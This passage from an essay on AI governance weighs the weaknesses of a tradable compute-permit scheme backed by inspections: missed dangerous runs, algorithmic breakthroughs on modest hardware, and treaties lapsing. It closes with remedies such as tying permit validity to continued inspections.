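The main objection is that all the protection against dangerous models then comes from the inspectors. If they miss a dangerous run, the permits won't stop it, because its developer can buy as many as it needs. Developers below the ceiling would also have no financial reason to become safer, while under Christoph's plan each improvement could save them money. That is an advantage of the multiplier, but it depends on evaluators who can measure the improvement. If they can't tell whether a model is above the ceiling, they probably can't tell whether its multiplier should be 0.5 or 2.

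Another objection is that both the permits and the inspections focus on large amounts of compute. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Plan A also tries to slow work on algorithms, but if that failed, a breakthrough could be more dangerous than it would be today, because the plan would have let the world build far more chips in the meantime.

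Separate oversight can also arrive late, as California's law on local pollution controls did, or it can lapse. A system that depends on the United States and China could lapse as arms-control treaties have. Alexander notes that the best precedent for the two countries, the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If inspections ended but companies kept their chips, any developer could use them for a run of any size.

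A government could reduce that danger by making permits valid only while inspections continue, and by starting inspections before it sells the first permit. It could add a multiplier with a narrow range for runs below the ceiling, once evaluators had a record of ratings that others could check.
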